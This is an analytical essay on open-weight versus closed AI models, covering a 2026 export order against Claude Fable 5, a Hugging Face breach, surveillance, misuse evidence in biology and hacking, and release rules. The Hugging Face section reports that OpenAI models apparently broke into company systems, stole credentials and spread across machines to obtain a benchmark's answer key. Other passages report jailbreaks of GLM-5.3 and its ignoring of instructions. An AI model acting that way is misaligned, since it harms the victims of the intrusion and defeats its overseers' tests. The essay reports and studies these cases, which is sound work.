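All the open models in OpenRouter's records are hosted. If a developer wrote half her code with Claude through OpenRouter and half with a Qwen model on her own gaming graphics card, OpenRouter's records would show her using only closed models. A survey of API spending would also miss the Qwen model, because she paid for the card and electricity, not tokens.

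Marketplace data also exclude much bigger users, such as a hospital that runs an open model on its own servers and so sends no requests to a marketplace. People with the strongest reason to run a model privately also have the strongest reason to turn off software that would report their use.

There is no good estimate of the share of AI use that is truly local. The data miss nearly all of it, but it could still be small. Token counts are also a poor measure of how much a local model matters to someone who can't use a hosted one. Three cases from 2026 provide better evidence of that.

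### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic had no practical way to tell foreigners from Americans, so it turned both models off for everyone.

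The order was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tells a particular company that it needs an export license. The bureau relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and cited a power to put interim controls on emerging technology. It also cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, although the order applied equally to British civilians. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, called this a significant new use of export controls. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

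The government gave Anthropic no detailed reason in writing. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic was defending its product, but it also had some reason to be careful because it was asking the same officials to lift the order.

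On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Goodman reported in *US government's clashes with AI pioneers over national security* that OpenAI, meanwhile, limited its new GPT-5.6 models to government-cleared partners. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Bove (2026) reported that Lutnick credited two weeks of work with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

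Claude Opus 4.8 remained available throughout the Fable 5 cutoff, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) pointed out, and so did other companies' closed models. No good count exists of what Fable users switched to, but the easiest switch would have been to an older Claude model.

Open models were also getting better in the same weeks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion weights, and Goniomma's *GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check* (2026) described it as the first open-weight model to feel close to the frontier in daily use. A London company that ran its work on GLM-5.2 would have lost nothing on June 12. It would not have needed its own chips, because a British or French cloud company could have hosted the model without an American license for the weights. American export rules also make an exception for published software, and weights that anyone can download fit that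 exception much better than a paid service does. The case is good evidence that open weights can weaken a government's gatekeeping power, but it provides little evidence for local models in particular, since an open model hosted outside the United States would have worked as well.

The cut-off was short, but it alarmed the British government. Al Carns, a member of Parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). Downing Street asked for an exemption, and The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that the reply was "zero chance." Washington had reportedly wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models entirely while officials assessed them, and had not singled out Britain (City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). That should still worry an ally, because it means a US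 decision cut off British hospitals without being aimed at Britain.

In July a House of Commons committee warned that British scientists could lose access to AI and other technologies "at a whim," according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026). By August the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent review, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026). (Lumenova sells software for managing such risks.) The review covers, among other things, what British firms lose if they go even a few weeks without a new frontier model while their competitors use it, and whether foreign users of the newest models could exploit flaws in British systems before anyone fixes them.

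Open models don't solve either problem very well. In early December, the best of them trailed the frontier by 93 days, about five times the 18 days that Fable 5 was off. A firm that switched to open models to avoid another such outage would always be using models that lagged the frontier by longer than the outage lasted. A bank defending itself against an attacker with the newest model also needs an equally good one, and no open model was that good in June. Open weights do give Britain a fallback if it loses access to all American models at once, but the Fable order didn't test this because it left every other American model running.

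The case shows how much control a single government office can have over closed models. One letter, sent without outside review, removed a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But the same power would be useful if a model turned out to be dangerous, and a letter like this could not have recalled GLM-5.2.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two weeks after Fable 5 came back, a different kind of restriction caused trouble for Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's internal systems. The agent uploaded a malicious dataset that ran commands on a company server. It then collected passwords and other credentials and spread to several groups of machines over a weekend.

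Hugging Face did not know whose model had hacked it. The hack turned out to be the work of OpenAI's models, apparently by accident. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they were trying to get the answer key to a test called ExploitGym, and they got it within hours.

To reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, the security team first sent the material to frontier models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The disclosure doesn't name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own infrastructure and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

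Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to detect the attack as well as analyze it. Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with the later analysis. A monitoring system that also uses language models detected the attack, but the company doesn't name those models.

Because Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 itself, nobody blocked its requests, and neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in the log left the company. A hosted copy would probably have answered the same requests if the host used no strict filters of its own, but Hugging Face would have had to send live credentials to another company during a break-in. The case is therefore much better evidence for local models than the Fable cut-off is.

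"Local" here, however, means a company's servers rather than a laptop. GLM-5.2's weights take up about 377 gigabytes at 4 bits each. One reader commented on the disclosure that four of Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computers can run the model. Each has 128 gigabytes of memory, so the weights would fit, and each cost about $4,000 when it went on sale in 2025. Another reader asked whether a much smaller company could manage with Qwen3.6 27B, which fits on one gaming card. The disclosure gives results only for GLM-5.2, so it doesn't show whether the smaller model would be enough.

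A closed provider could also have solved the first problem by checking who its customer was. After the incident, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a trusted access program that lets it use frontier models without the restrictive filters, according to The Record. If Hugging Face had joined such a program a month earlier, its requests might have gone through, but it would still have depended on permission from OpenAI, whose models had attacked it.

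Hugging Face has an interest in showing that open models are useful, but its conclusion is fairly modest. The company advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack, and adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Few companies have as many chips or as much experience with open models as Hugging Face. A typical victim setting up GLM-5.2 for the first time during an attack might have lost as much time on setup as the model saved.

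The company still depended on AI developers. It avoided American providers' refusals by using GLM-5.2, a strong model that the Chinese lab Z.ai had chosen to publish. If Z.ai had trained the model to overlook certain attackers, the team might not have noticed, although nothing suggests this happened.

### Activists and the governments they oppose

Hugging Face could eventually get a closed provider to trust it, but a protest organizer in an authoritarian country may be unable to prove who she is without putting herself in danger. Gladstein (2026) argues in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* that such people need models they can run themselves. He works with the Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group that trains activists to use AI.

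Gladstein argues that OpenAI or Anthropic can read what a user writes, so a government can demand the records, and a spy or dishonest employee can steal them. (Under Anthropic's 30-day retention policy for Fable 5, which the company said helped it study jailbreaks, someone has a month to request the data.) Closed services also usually require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes much of the world. An activist with a downloaded model has none of these problems, and Gladstein concludes that open weights are the only way for a dissident to use AI without leaking information to the state.

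The danger a closed service poses to Gladstein's imagined dissident depends a lot on where the dissident lives. An American company that wants to do business in India may honor requests from Indian courts and police. Iran has no such influence over OpenAI, which doesn't offer its services there. An Iranian who reached a foreign host through an encrypted connection might be reasonably safe from a legal demand, though not from a spy at the host. A hosted open model could therefore protect some activists if the host is out of their government's reach and keeps few records.

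China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, although Gladstein also writes that nobody can stop a person from downloading a model from a site like it. People in China can still get a model through a VPN or from a friend's USB stick, and one copy can be shared with any number of users, but this takes some skill and may attract attention. A local model doesn't protect its owner from spyware or from police who seize the laptop. In either case, a chat history on the laptop could be worse for the owner than one on a server abroad.

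The models are a bigger obstacle. Gladstein calls local AI "the holy grail" but says it is at an early stage and that models small enough for a phone can't run the personal agents activists need. A phone with 8 gigabytes of memory, for example, has little room for the journalist's 6.7-gigabyte model alongside its operating system and apps. An agent needs still more memory to hold a long record of its work.

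He describes activists who have built online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to communicate when the internet goes down, all by talking to agents. He helped with the training, so his firsthand account is good evidence that agents are useful to small groups with little money. It is weaker evidence of what the same people could do with a model small enough to run on a phone. The journalist could more easily rely on a local model, because translating and summarizing leaked emails requires a decent laptop but no agent.

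Authoritarian governments use open models too. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta could do little about a copy the researchers already had. In October 2025 Reuters found a dozen Chinese military procurement notices from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models.

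*Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a surveillance tool that appeared to run on a version of Llama. The tool searched social media for calls to protest against the Chinese government. Its makers said it sent reports to the Chinese authorities, which OpenAI could not confirm. People using accounts that probably originated in China had asked ChatGPT to debug the tool's code and write sales material for it. OpenAI banned the accounts, but it found out about the tool only because its makers had also used ChatGPT, and no provider would have seen it if they had done all the work with Llama.

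A government could use a single rack of chips to examine every message sent by ten million people. If each person sends 50 messages a day, with 20 tokens in each, that comes to 10 billion tokens a day. The rack of 72 Nvidia chips described earlier can write about 35 billion tokens a day, and models read faster than they write. Encrypted messaging would protect people from this surveillance far better than a local model would, because the rack can examine only messages the government can intercept in readable form.

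It is harder to say how much open weights add to a government's power. China has several strong AI labs and would have capable models even if Meta had never released Llama, so open weights probably add little there. A government that can afford a few racks of servers but has no lab of its own probably gains more, but much less public evidence exists about such governments. The Chinese examples became public because researchers published papers, someone used ChatGPT to fix a bug, and the military advertised its purchases.

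## The costs in misuse and lost oversight

A company that runs a model as a service can do four things that nobody can do for a model on a stranger's computer:

- screen requests and answers, and block some of them
- suspend a user's account
- repair the model after release, so that every user gets the fix at once
- trace an incident through logs of which account asked for what

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but people who have the old one can keep using it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can label everything its service produces as AI-made, while a local user can leave the label off. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models and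 has an interest in rules that let it keep releasing them.

Losing these four powers does little harm if a model adds nothing to what criminals could already do. The harm therefore depends on the model's marginal risk, which researchers have measured mostly in biology and hacking.

### Beginners in a biology lab

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with the physical work of biology. From June to August 2025, they gave 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience eight weeks in a lab. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind then offered, with the companies' misuse filters turned off. After practicing with basic equipment, the participants attempted a series of tasks that together resemble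 making a virus from its genetic code.

Hong and colleagues report that only 5.2% of the AI group (about four people) and 6.6% of the internet group (about five) completed the core tasks. AI users did get a little further. Active Site, which ran the trial, reports in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that they had more success at 16 of 17 steps. The researchers estimate that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference.

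The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give ordinary beginners the skills of a virologist. It can't rule out a smaller effect, because a trial in which nine people finish would usually fail to detect even a doubling of the success rate. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and may lack only one piece of knowledge.

All the models in the trial were closed, but with their filters off they were a reasonable substitute for equally capable open models. Open models this capable now exist, since Kimi K2.6 outscores GPT-5, which came out as the trial was ending. The result is therefore reassuring about open models that match the best models of mid-2025, but much less reassuring about the best open models available in December 2026.

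A second experiment tested work at a computer instead of in a lab, and the result was very different. Scale Labs, working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and two universities, found that beginners with AI beat trained experts on several tests of biosecurity knowledge and planning, and consistently beat beginners who had only the internet. The models' refusals did not seem to hinder participants much. If closed models were already answering most of these questions, an open model of the same quality would have added little risk. Companies with closed models have since tightened their biology filters, so an equally capable open model would add more risk now than it would have then.

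OpenAI measured marginal risk more directly before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers made versions of the model that were as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and compared them with existing models. These versions did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model and only slightly better in biology than existing open models, so OpenAI released the model. The method is sensible, but each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every new open model added 10% to what an attacker could do, ten releases would multiply the total by 2.6, even if no single release looked alarming. Tse and colleagues warn of the same problem and want developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time.

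### GLM-5.3 and its testers

Government agencies test how well new open models can hack. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) finished testing GLM-5.2 on July 8, three weeks after its release. CAISI found it about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, but still rated it significantly below the strongest closed American models. Britain's AISI came to a similar conclusion. CAISI later found that Kimi K3, an open model released in July, beat GLM-5.2.

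Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. The model has 320 billion weights, which take up 160 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so it could fit on two desktop computers with 128 gigabytes apiece. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security companies tested the model, then released them under a license that lets anyone use and change them.

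Anthropic published its own tests a month later. In April it had limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders because the model could build complete exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break in) without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that GLM-5.3 is also good at this. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

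Fasano and colleagues also tried simple ways of getting GLM-5.3 to help attackers, which worked between 64% and 100% of the time. None worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. This shows that Z.ai's safeguards were weak, though stronger ones would only have delayed a determined attacker who had the weights. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but others have confirmed its main finding about capability. CAISI, quoted in the same report, had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

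The Japanese figure is the closest of these to a measure of marginal risk. Because criminals could not get Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 should be compared with the best model they already had. By that measure it was a big step, though probably a smaller one than the doubling suggests, since Kimi K3 had been available for about a month and was already ahead of GLM-5.2.

Longer attacks are harder. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks and that the model completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model. Counting a single success is generous, because a real attacker who fails several times may set off an alarm. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 also repeatedly ignored instructions, which is a danger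 to honest users.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied to Anthropic on October 6. According to Blanco's summary, Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the month or more since its weights came out, and argued that this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of a known attack does count against predictions of immediate disaster. But a month is short, attackers have no reason to name the model they used, and victims can rarely identify it from the damage.

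### What attackers have done so far

The first official sign of a change came seven weeks after Lambert's reply, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using agent software designed for testing a client's defenses, above all a program called Artex, which was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission. The NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to such software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers."

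The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, but the notice, as Martin reports it, doesn't attribute the rise to a particular model. The "or" also matters because illegal resellers sell access to a model, often a closed one, through somebody else's account. An unknown part of the rise therefore went through services that a company was supposed to be watching. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) had described the same mixture in July, with open models improving while underground markets sold customized models and ways around closed models' safeguards.

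The NCSC also noted that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. The added risk it describes is that attacks become faster and cheaper. That can still do a lot of harm, since attackers may be willing to spend a few dollars running an agent against a small company that was never worth a skilled hacker's time.

Some of the best-documented attacks used closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of the work of attacking about 30 organizations. Anthropic closed the accounts and warned the targets, which nobody could have done if the group had used a local model. Mishcon de Reya points out that such reports probably understate what the most careful attackers do, because those attackers may choose open models to avoid being seen.

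Monitoring closed models may also become less useful. Anthropic found that the techniques a user asked about were the best guide to how dangerous that user was. It expects this to change as attackers build software that splits an operation into steps and links them together. Each request may then look harmless, as many did in the 2025 campaign. If so, the difference in oversight between closed and local models will shrink because closed models have become harder to monitor.

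### Sexual abuse imagery

The clearest harm from local models so far is AI-made child sexual abuse imagery. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it taken down, reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-made images in a month. Its analysts examined 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be illegal. The charity warned that offenders could download everything they needed and work offline with no chance of detection. As the tools improved, the number of AI-made abuse videos it found rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025. These figures include only videos its analysts came across, and don't show which software made them.

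Adults are also victims. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants made to imitate particular people. Of these, 96% depicted women, and many were intended for making sexual images. Users had downloaded the variants nearly 15 million times.

Marginal risk is easiest to see here. Most closed image services refuse such requests, but a home computer is enough to make the images, and even one can do serious harm. However, the harm comes from models already on people's computers, and forbidding the release of a new open language model would not remove them.

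Closed services have produced this kind of harm too, and faster. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, estimated from a sample that users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, generated about 3 million sexualized images over 11 days around New Year 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Grok was built into the social network X, so users could make and publish the images in the same place. xAI restricted the feature after a public outcry and several government investigations. It could have done so earlier, but its control of the model didn't protect anyone until it chose to use that control.

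| Harm | How people reached the model | Who could intervene |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Espionage against about 30 organizations, 2025 | Closed service | Anthropic closed the accounts |
| Sexualized images on X, 2025–2026 | Closed service | xAI restricted the feature, after a delay |
| Abuse images on dark-web forums, since 2023 | Mostly local models | Police, after finding an offender some other way |
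| AI-assisted attacks in Britain, since September 2026 | Open models and resold access, in unknown proportions | Victims, and account providers for the resold part |

### Attackers and defenders

Supporters of open models expect them to help defenders more than attackers. This is plausible in cybersecurity, because both sides use models to find flaws, and defenders can fix the ones they find first. Z.ai says it used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). It rated 1,097 of them medium or high in severity, and some were about 40 years old. The Hugging Face break-in showed another benefit, because the company could use its own copy of a model to analyze evidence that closed models refused to process.

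Restricted release can also help defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that the organizations Anthropic admitted to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws. These organizations had a head start of four to five months before the weights of a comparable model became public. The disadvantage is that Anthropic chose who got the head start. Defenders it left out, such as a volunteer who maintains a widely used program or a hospital in a country Anthropic had not considered, had to wait for an open model, which criminals got on the same day.

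After a defender finds a flaw, someone has to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that was missed. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon cites a saying among security researchers that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the target's server, but a bank that lets an agent change its own servers needs approval from people who will be blamed if payments stop.

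The events of 2026 support both sides. Software makers issued fixes at a record rate over the summer, and Martin noted that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared by late September. Two months later, the NCSC was reporting such a rise. Openness probably helps well-staffed defenders at least as much as attackers. The balance of benefit and harm is worse for the many organizations that install fixes late or never, which were the ones the NCSC was warning.

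Biology is less favorable to defenders than software is. A software company can send a repair to a million computers overnight, but vaccines have to be given to people one at a time. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorized it in December. Trials, manufacturing and approval took nearly all of those eleven months. A better AI model could shorten the design stage, but that stage was already short.

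Attackers also face slow physical work, as most participants in Hong and colleagues' trial discovered. But an attacker has to succeed only once, in one place, while defenders have to protect whole populations. Most biologists can do defensive work without open weights, because they belong to universities and companies that a closed provider can check. Open weights do help some biologists, such as those in countries where no closed provider offers its biology models. On present evidence, the case for openness as a defense is fairly good in cybersecurity and weak in biology.

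### Oversight is power too

A provider has to read every request to find the few that are dangerous. Suppose a service handles a billion requests a day, 1,000 of them malicious, and its filter catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging one in a thousand harmless requests. It will catch 950 malicious requests and flag about a million harmless ones. The provider can then block the million harmless requests or have staff or another AI model review them. Either way, it learns a great deal about people who have done nothing wrong.

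A provider can also exclude people for reasons that have little to do with their conduct. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms from countries it doesn't serve, including China, wherever those companies operate. Anthropic's reason was national security, and it may be a good one, but an engineer in Singapore could lose access because of who owned her employer.

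People who can alter a model can remove government censorship as well as safeguards against crime. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, AI services offered to the Chinese public must uphold "core socialist values," and companies register their models with the authorities. DeepSeek's R1 model accordingly avoided questions about the 1989 massacre around Tiananmen Square. Because R1's weights were public, the American company Perplexity could retrain it to answer them, and it released the retrained model in February 2025. From the Chinese government's point of view, Perplexity had removed a safeguard.

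Oversight therefore harms some people and benefits others, and its value depends on who exercises it. The two kinds of control are still not morally equal, and a filter that stops bomb-making instructions is not a worrying form of censorship. A provider that published its rules, let users appeal, and kept requests for a few days instead of a month would have most of the safety benefit with less power over its customers.

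### What remains without it

Testing before release is the most valuable control that remains, because someone can still stop the release. Developers can also leave hazardous material out of the training data, which Tse and colleagues regard as one of the most durable defenses for open models, since nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never had. This defense is incomplete because a model can still work with information that a user supplies, and researchers don't yet know exactly which training material produces which abilities. It suits biology, where a fairly small body of knowledge is dangerous, much better than hacking, because writing good code requires knowing how code fails.

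So far the government tests have come too late for this purpose. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 three weeks after its release and GLM-5.3 roughly three weeks after its weights came out. CAISI warned defenders about its findings, but it could not change the models people had already downloaded.

Model hubs can still remove or restrict access to a dangerous variant. In May 2025, Civitai, a popular site for image models, banned variants that imitate real people, under pressure from its card-payment processors. The ban made such variants harder to find, although existing copies remained in use. Payment companies, which have no public mandate, can thus end up deciding what a model site may carry. Hubs also have a technical problem. Tse and colleagues note that when someone modifies a model and uploads it again, the original's conditions of use often disappear.

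Cloud hosts can do more to prevent misuse of the largest models. Few criminals can run Kimi K3 at home, so most would have to rent machines or buy the model's output from a host. Either company can check who is paying and cut them off. This safeguard is much weaker for GLM-5.3, which fits on two desktop computers, and it will weaken further as smaller models improve. A company that rents out bare machines also can't see what its customers run on them unless it monitors them far more closely than most now do.

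Criminal law applies no matter which model an offender uses. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of children. Instagram reported him after he allegedly sent such images to a 15-year-old boy, and police then searched his laptop. No AI company had noticed what he was doing. People who never share such images are harder to catch and possibly harder to punish. In February 2025 the judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images, because the Supreme Court has long protected the private possession of obscene material at home. The government appealed, and the other charges remained.

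### Rules for releasing weights

The European Union's AI Act, the most developed law on the subject, gives open models an exemption that shrinks as they become more capable. A developer that publishes the weights under a free and open-source license, along with information on the model's design and use, doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must provide to regulators and customers. It must still respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data.

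The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk," which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models, open or closed, must test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, report incidents and protect the models against theft. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight in use. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights at a time, so it would pass the threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens, about as many as Moonshot used for a much smaller model in 2025. K3 might not qualify for the exemption anyway, because the European Commission's guidelines exclude licenses that restrict commercial use, and K3's license requires large resellers to make a separate agreement.

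Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Such an order would end a closed model's use in Europe, but if the model were open, it would only stop further official downloads, and the copies already on people's computers would keep working. Someone who modifies a model heavily enough takes on the developer's duties for the changed version, though the law can't do much about an anonymous uploader.

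The voluntary framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai is meant to fill the gap before release. Under it, a developer judges four things together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do in the worst case, and how well society could withstand the harm. The developer then rates the model green, yellow or red. A green model can be released in full, a yellow one needs restrictions, such as giving approved researchers access first, and a red one stays unreleased. Under the framework, an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because it has no filters or account checks to fall back on.

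The framework is a serious document, and notable for coming partly from a company that stands to lose by it. But it sets no numerical thresholds and leaves the judgment to the developer. It presents GLM-5.3, which had two weeks of outside testing, as an example of careful release, while Anthropic's report describes the same model as having been released without meaningful safeguards. Both descriptions can be true, since a developer can learn from testing how dangerous a model is without making it any safer. The framework also leaves out the risk that people will lose control of AI systems, on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows open release increases it.

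In July 2026, reports suggested that some US officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open models. Amodei argued on Anthropic's behalf that a ban would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses," and would shield American AI companies from competition. He is right, and Anthropic would have been among the companies shielded. A ban would also have left American firms that want open weights with models further behind the frontier, increasing market concentration without reducing misuse.

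A ban on hosting the models in American data centers would have reduced misuse more, since most of the world's AI chips are there, but it would also have hurt honest customers more. Amodei acknowledges that the mandatory tests he prefers would need China to take part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China would be in as much danger as anyone.

### Has misuse led to more central control?

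Bostrom's argument that wide access could end in surveillance depends on misuse frightening people into giving the authorities more power. This step can be checked against history, and something like it has happened in a few cases, most of which involved closed models.

The most forceful response was the US government's order against Fable 5, which followed a reported jailbreak rather than any known attack. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have also begun to require organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Fear of misuse has therefore strengthened the two companies' position as gatekeepers.

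A real tragedy had a similar effect in Canada. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user whose conversations described gun violence, but decided not to tell the police. In February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Canadian ministers demanded an explanation, and OpenAI agreed to report more users to the police. That change, which many people would support, means that a private company passes more of its customers' conversations to the state than before.

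The nearest case for local models is from Britain, where the government announced in February 2025 that it would make it a crime to possess AI tools designed to produce child abuse images, with up to five years in prison. The same package proposed letting border officers require people to unlock their phones for inspection if the officers reasonably suspect them of posing a sexual risk to children. Misuse of software that runs at home therefore contributed to a proposed power to search private devices. That power depends on suspicion of a particular person, so it is much more limited than monitoring everyone who owns a capable computer.

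No government is known to have imposed general monitoring of private computers because of something a person did with a local model. That is weak evidence against the theory, which is about what would follow a catastrophe, because none has happened. Meanwhile, governments and companies have added controls to closed services with accounts and logs, where controls are easiest to apply. This gives people who dislike being watched another reason to run a model at home.

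## Ways of distributing inference capacity, compared

A country doesn't have to choose between closed services and laptops. It could distribute inference capacity in at least five ways:

- A few closed providers serve nearly everyone.
- Many competing hosts sell access to the same open models.
- Public or cooperative computing centers serve citizens, researchers and small firms.
- People run models on personal machines, either alone or pooled over the internet.
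- Developers publish most models openly but release the most dangerous capabilities late, or only to users they have vetted. This is staged release.

Many countries already have some of each, though public centers and pooled home machines are tiny compared with commercial data centers. Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) describes SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data center. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the center had the computing power of 1.1 million H100 chips in August and had cost $35.8 billion.

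### Public computing centers

Switzerland has gone furthest in building a public model. In September 2025, two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, along with its training data and code. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports training the larger version, which has 70 billion weights, on up to 4,096 chips of the Alps supercomputer. The main run took about 6 million chip-hours. Alps has 10,752 chips, each roughly equal to an H100, so it has about 1% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in the United States. If Colossus 2's chips worked together as efficiently, they could supply 6 million chip-hours in under six hours.

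People have downloaded Apertus more than four million times, and its community lead knows of at least 70 outside deployments (Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). The canton of Ticino is adopting it to translate administrative documents, including the migration office's personal files. Bajour, a Basel news outlet, runs Apertus on its own hardware to search years of parliamentary transcripts (EPFL, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*), which is close to what the journalist with the leaked emails needs.

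Apertus is much less useful for difficult work. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds on it, told Ibrahim that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. At the pace of progress Mozilla measured, models two years ahead can finish tasks about 20 times as long. Some of the lag comes from the choice to exclude text whose owners had opted out of AI training. One of the project's leaders says Apertus isn't meant to compete with private companies' frontier models.

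Training a public model also doesn't make it available to the public as a service. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) explains that national supercomputing centers aren't set up to answer requests around the clock. Public AI, a nonprofit, offers Apertus and other public institutions' models through a free website that sends requests to donated machines in several countries. For the Apertus launch, it planned to use 24 older Nvidia chips in Amazon's Zurich data center, at a cost of about $124,000 in credits over three months, according to Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026). It aimed to serve 2,500 people at once, which would cost about $17 a month per simultaneous user. The capacity for one simultaneous user could serve many people, since few chat all day.

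So money isn't the main obstacle to a small public service, but demand may be. Public AI counted 1,534 active users two months after the launch, a figure described as not very reliable in its notes, *meeting 2025-11-10* (2025). The service also partly depended on large companies. Amazon provided the Zurich chips and the software that filtered requests, and Intel later backed more machines in the same region. Public AI sent some traffic to an Austrian host and a German supercomputing center, so it could have kept running at a reduced level without Amazon.

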